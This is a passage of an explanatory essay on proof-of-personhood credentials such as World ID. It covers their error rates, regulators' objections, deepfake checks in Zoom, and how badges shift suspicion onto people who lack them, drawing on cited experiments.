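If a system made one false match per billion comparisons, it would wrongly reject about 1.8% of newcomers as duplicates with 18 million people enrolled, and 63% with a billion enrolled. At one false match per trillion comparisons, it would reject about 0.002% and 0.1%. These error rates are illustrative, not World's. Adler and colleagues also warn that accuracy may differ between demographic groups. Someone who is wrongly rejected has to prove that they never enrolled, which is hard to do.

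Checking official documents avoids the need for a new biometric scan. Many passports have a chip with digitally signed data, so a credential issuer can detect forgeries electronically. The government of British Columbia already issues a credential similar to the one Adler and colleagues propose. But about 850 million people have no official identity document, and refugees may struggle to get or keep one. A dual national with two passports could also get two credentials unless the issuer has another way to spot duplicates.

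Other people can also vouch for an applicant, as a mutual contact did for the journalist Gabe Bullard. Vouching works well for showing that someone exists, but *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020) argues that it works badly for showing that they have no second identity, because people can easily hide one. A man's colleagues and his tennis club could each honestly vouch for him without knowing that he had enrolled through both. One remedy is a "pseudonym party", where everyone who wants a credential attends in person at the same time, since nobody can be in two places at once, but anyone who is ill, at work or far away would miss out.

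Organisations can also vouch for people. The social network Bluesky lets selected organisations, such as the New York Times, give badges to accounts they recognise. *Onions in the ATmosphere* (2026) counts 7,835 verified accounts among Bluesky's 45 million, or about one in 5,700. Bullard's source was worried about scams, which humans can run too, so a badge from his publisher might have reassured her more than an iris scan. But these badges reveal who the person is, and applicants without such an affiliation have to be notable to get one.

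### World ID by late 2026

By July 2026 Orbs had verified more than 18 million people, according to Eightco (2026), a company that has invested in World's cryptocurrency. More than 39 million people had joined the network, so over half had not been scanned. Protos' *Over half of World ID holders haven’t scanned their eyeballs* describes a similar gap in April 2025, with 26 million IDs but only about 12 million people scanned. The relevant figure here is the number of people scanned, which grew by almost half in those 15 months.

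Most people still can't easily get a scan. World's ID app became available in more than 150 countries in October 2026, but its "Proof of Human" requires a visit to an Orb (EconoTimes, *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries*, 2026). In June 2026 Tools for Humanity, which had just laid off staff, said it would focus on the United States, Britain, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Biometric Update says the project has struggled to show revenue. Shopifreaks (2026), an e-commerce newsletter, put the number of users in North America at about 1.1 million in April, well under 1% of the population.

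Several regulators have objected to how World recruits people and what it collects. Torpey lists orders from three places:

- In May 2024 Hong Kong's privacy commissioner told the project to stop scanning, and called its collection of face and iris images "unnecessary and excessive".
- In May 2025 Kenya's High Court ordered it to delete the biometric data it had collected there, because it had obtained consent by offering people its currency.
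- In October 2025 the Philippines' privacy commission ordered it to stop, on the ground that the currency put "undue influence" on people and made their consent invalid.

The IAPP (2025), an association of privacy professionals, reports that authorities in Bavaria, Brazil, South Korea and Spain have also investigated it. Adler and colleagues report that some places have since lifted their restrictions.

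Tools for Humanity responds that users keep the Orb's images on their own phones and that outsiders can inspect its code. This is relevant to Hong Kong's complaint about how much data the project collected, but it doesn't answer the Kenyan and Philippine objections, which concern why people agreed to the scan. Zero-knowledge proofs, which can protect people's privacy after they enrol, can't show that they enrolled freely.

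Companies are testing World ID for several purposes. Tinder has expanded a trial in Japan and the United States, and the band Thirty Seconds to Mars will reserve some tickets for verified humans on its 2027 tour, according to TechIntelPro. *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) describes tools that World launched for banks in October 2026, though Torpey notes that the launch named no bank as a customer. These trials show that companies are interested in World ID, but they do not establish whether it reduces fraud or makes people trust each other more.

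### What a badge can prove

A "verified human" badge can suggest several different things, and a proof of one doesn't establish the others.

| Claim | What can support it | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A human exists | A passport, a body scan or an acquaintance's word | The person may have many accounts |
| The human is unique | A check for duplicates at enrolment | Someone else may now be using the credential |
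| The human is present now | A live check of the person's face | Software may be supplying the words |
| The human wrote this message | Drafts, or someone watching them write | They may have copied it from a chatbot |

World says its ID lets someone prove that they are "a real, unique human", which covers the first two claims. World's tool for Zoom meetings, which became generally available to business customers in October 2026, is meant to establish the third. The tool compares the participant's Orb photograph, a new selfie and an image from the meeting. If all three match, a badge appears on the participant's video. According to Zoom (2026), hosts can also require everyone to pass the check before joining, or request a check of any participant during the call.

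World advertises the tool with the case of an employee at the engineering firm Arup, who transferred $25.6 million in 2024 after a video call in which every other participant was a deepfake. The check could well have prevented this, because a face copied from a colleague would not have matched a fraudster's own Orb photograph. Torpey reports that a single check keeps the badge on a Zoom account for 24 hours by default, and that employers can extend this to 30 days. An old badge doesn't show who is on camera now, and it could make a deepfake more convincing if someone has taken over the account. The tool analyses video but not audio, according to CMOtech US, so it doesn't test whether the voice is real. A new check takes a few seconds and would be worth doing before a large payment.

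The fourth claim has become more important now that people can give account access to personal AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for their users. If Maria's agent emails a friend from her verified account, the account belongs to a real and unique human, but Maria may never have seen the message.

Adler and colleagues think credentials could show that a real person stands behind an agent, and World is working on this with the identity company Okta. Websites could then suspend that person if the agent caused harm, but the friend still wouldn't know whether Maria meant what the email said. Maria could confirm each message with a face check before sending it, but this would prove only that she approved it. The counsellors on the Indian helpline had the same difficulty with AI-drafted replies that they approved but did not write.

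Proof that a person approved the words is often enough, though. When someone signs a contract, the other party needs to know that they agreed to it, not that they typed it. Adler and colleagues also describe a man who loses the ability to speak fluently and uses AI to speak in his own voice. Companies that filter out AI voices keep mistaking him for a scammer. A credential could help him by showing that he is human, however he produces his words. He would still fail if the companies demanded proof that no AI was involved.

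### How credentials change suspicion of everyone else

Suppose a site has 1,000 accounts and 100 of them (10%) are bots. If 60% of the 900 humans hold credentials and no bots do, 540 accounts are certainly human. The other 460 include all 100 bots, so bots make up 22% of them. If 90% of the humans hold credentials, only 90 humans lack them, and bots make up 53% of the uncredentialed accounts.

Bots may also rent credentials from people willing to sell access. With bot share *p*, credentials held by a share *a* of humans and a share *r* of bots, the bot share of uncredentialed accounts is

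*p*(1 − *r*) / (*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*)).

| Who holds a credential | Bots among credentialed accounts | Bots among the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 10% |
| 60% of humans, no bots | 0% | 22% |
| 90% of humans, no bots | 0% | 53% |
| 60% of humans, 20% of bots | 3.6% | 18% |
| 99% of humans, no bots | 0% | 92% |

The last row could describe a site where every human applies for a credential and the issuer wrongly rejects 1% of them. The uncredentialed group would then contain nine real people and 100 bots. Wider adoption leaves fewer people without a credential, but those people face much stronger suspicion.

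This suspicion can shut people out of dealings they used to have. Suppose trusting a human gains 15 and trusting a bot loses 85, so that trusting a stranger is worthwhile while the chance of a bot is below 15%. Suppose also that 900 of 1,000 accounts are human and 100 are bots. Before credentials, it makes sense to trust every account, for a net gain of 5,000. Once 60% of the humans have credentials, it makes sense to trust only those 540 people, for a gain of 8,100, because bots make up about 22% of the remaining accounts. The people doing the trusting are better off, but they now refuse 360 honest people whom they used to trust and who are no less trustworthy than before.

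Renting weakens the protection for credential holders, which matters more when the stakes are higher. A 3.6% chance of a bot is low enough for the dealings just described. But if a wrong decision could lose 99 times what a right one would gain, the highest acceptable chance is 1%, and the risk would exceed that if six of the 100 bots rented credentials. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms", where people pass the check and then hand their accounts to software. Limiting each credential to one account per site would make this more expensive, because a renter whose bot was caught would lose access to the site.

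The example assumes the number of bots stays the same. If credentials made running bots so unprofitable that half the bots left, bots would make up 12% of uncredentialed accounts instead of 22%, and people without credentials would lose much less. A system that drives bots away could therefore help people who never join it, while one that only labels its members mostly shifts suspicion onto non-members.

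Adler and colleagues recognise that people may dismiss what uncredentialed users say, and compare this to the liar's dividend. They also cite a result in economics called unravelling. If people with something good to show can show it, observers will assume the worst of anyone who stays silent, and more people will then feel they have to show it. The full result requires that everyone with something good to show can show it easily. A refugee without papers can't, and someone who distrusts the issuer may choose not to, but an observer who ignores these reasons will treat both as probable bots. Some readers already reason this way about Substack writers who switch off the AI scan.

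For now, lacking a World ID is hardly any reason to suspect that an account is a bot. If 0.3% of the humans on the example site held one, bots would make up 10.03% of the accounts without one, compared with 10% of all accounts.

### Experiments with badges and labels

Adler and colleagues hope that knowing an account is human will reduce false accusations and improve conversations. Experiments have mostly tested badges that confirm who someone is, and these may work differently from badges that confirm only that someone is human.

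Powers, Gravel and colleagues (2024), in *I can say I’m John Travolta…but I’m not John Travolta*, showed 1,600 Americans pairs of invented, contradictory social media posts, such as two from accounts that both looked official. Participants said which post was more likely to be correct, then read a possible policy for awarding verification badges and judged the posts again. They were more likely to believe the account with the badge if the policy required a government ID and allowed only notable accounts. Charging for the badge did not affect which post they believed, though they strongly disliked the idea.

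A personhood credential doesn't confirm its holder's name or importance, so it might have much less effect. The experiment also can't show whether a badge harms the account without one, because participants compared two posts. The badge could have made its holder seem more believable, the other account less believable, or both.

A badge may also have very little effect when nobody explains it. In two studies, with 748 and 2,041 participants, Vaidya, Votipka and Mazurek (2019) found that badges on unfamiliar accounts had no significant effect on whether people would share a tweet or act on it. Most participants understood that a badge showed the account was authentic, not that the tweet was true. But in *Virtual lab coats*, a 2024 experiment with explained badges, people confused authenticity with truth, and believed sources with a verified credential more even when the credential was unrelated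 to the topic. If people treat a human badge this way, they may trust a verified stranger's medical advice even though an iris scan confirmed only that the stranger is human.

*Bootstrapping Trust in Online Dating* (2013) found that users reported more trust when they saw a mock-up badge for profiles whose details matched the person's Facebook page. Users were reacting to a design rather than deciding whether to meet anyone, and the badge covered facts such as age and relationship status.

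The closest test of how labels affect unlabelled material used images. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts each, six with real photographs and six with AI images. Some participants saw labels on three of the AI images. Labelled images seemed about 0.27 standard deviations less authentic. Unlabelled images, including the other three AI images, seemed more authentic by about a fifth as much.

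A badge for humans might make accounts without one seem slightly less human. In the bargaining experiment by Godazgar and colleagues, players labelled "Human" gained at the expense of those labelled "AI". Lacking a badge is much weaker evidence of being an AI than an AI label is, so any loss to people without badges would probably be smaller. A site could measure this loss by introducing human badges in some randomly chosen discussion groups but not others, and comparing how members treat the same people without badges.

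Trust may also depend on whether people know who did the checking. In a university course described in *Verified, not generated* (2026), students trusted AI study materials labelled as checked by an expert. They trusted the checker, whom they knew from tutorials, more than the AI. According to the study, a label can stay in place after the checking has become careless. An employer that leaves a Zoom badge active for 30 days takes a similar risk.

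Verified people can also behave badly. *In Bad Faith* (2026) examined replies to popular posts by news organisations and governments on X, where users can pay for verification. It classed 81% of replies from verified accounts as bad faith, compared with 68% of all replies. X also placed replies from verified accounts higher, at an average position of 33, compared with 60 for those from other accounts. The sample doesn't represent X as a whole, and X's badge isn't proof of personhood. But if a site gave credentialed users the same advantage, people without credentials would lose readers as well as trust.

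### Optional, limited and compulsory checks

A credential is most useful where a service needs to count people. When an American regulator asked the public about internet rules in 2017, bots submitted nearly 18 million comments. Limiting each credential to one comment would make it much harder to flood the regulator this way, and harder for officials to dismiss real comments as the work of bots. Concert tickets and free trials are similar, because most of the harm comes from one person posing as many.

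Credentials do much less against fraud that depends on a single convincing relationship. Most of the romance scammers, paid reviewers and propaganda workers described earlier were human and could have passed an iris scan. A credential would limit how many accounts each of them could run, but a victim might trust a scammer more after seeing a badge showing that the account belongs to a real person.

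An optional badge puts the least direct pressure on users, but it can still harm those who decline it, as the worked example shows. Sites could reduce this harm by using credentials without displaying them. For example, a forum could limit new accounts without credentials to five posts a day and set no limit for credentialed users. This would slow down bots without giving readers a badge to compare people by. The penalties in the Airbnb and bargaining experiments came mainly from such comparisons, so hiding the credential might prevent some of the harm. However, nobody in those experiments used credentials, and the limit would still inconvenience honest newcomers.

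Checks for particular purposes can be stricter. A company could require a live face check before a $1 million transfer but not for a weekly team meeting. A discussion site might need to know that each account belongs to a different person but have no reason to learn users' names. Asking only for what the purpose requires protects privacy and reduces how much people lose access to if they can't get a credential. Adler and colleagues suggest that services ask for credentials for extra features and leave the basic service open to everyone.

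Compulsory checks protect credentialed users most and exclude the most people. If the example site required credentials when 60% of humans and 20% of bots had them, it would remove 80 bots and 360 people, and bots would fall from 10% of accounts to 3.6%. With 90% of humans enrolled, it would remove 80 bots and 90 people. A concert ticket seller might accept excluding that many people, but a benefits office or a bank that is someone's only way to get paid should not, unless it offers another way to get access, such as visiting a branch.

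Compulsion can also come from outside the site. World offers to put Orbs in offices so that employees can enrol at work, and financial firms including Bain Capital plan to install them. The Kenyan court and the Philippine commission thought that offering cryptocurrency was enough to undermine consent. Employees may find it harder to refuse a manager than to turn down cryptocurrency, even if the scan is officially voluntary. Governments could abuse the system more seriously by denying credentials to dissidents, whose posts would then look like the work of bots.

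Credentials also make mistakes harder to escape. Today, someone wrongly banned as a bot can usually open another account. If each person were limited to one account, the site would recognise their nullifier and keep them out. A fair system would therefore need to have a person review bans and rejected applications, and let people keep using essential services while they wait. The reviewer may need to know more about the applicant than the credential reveals, so someone who chose the system for its privacy might have to give some of it up to prove that they are human.
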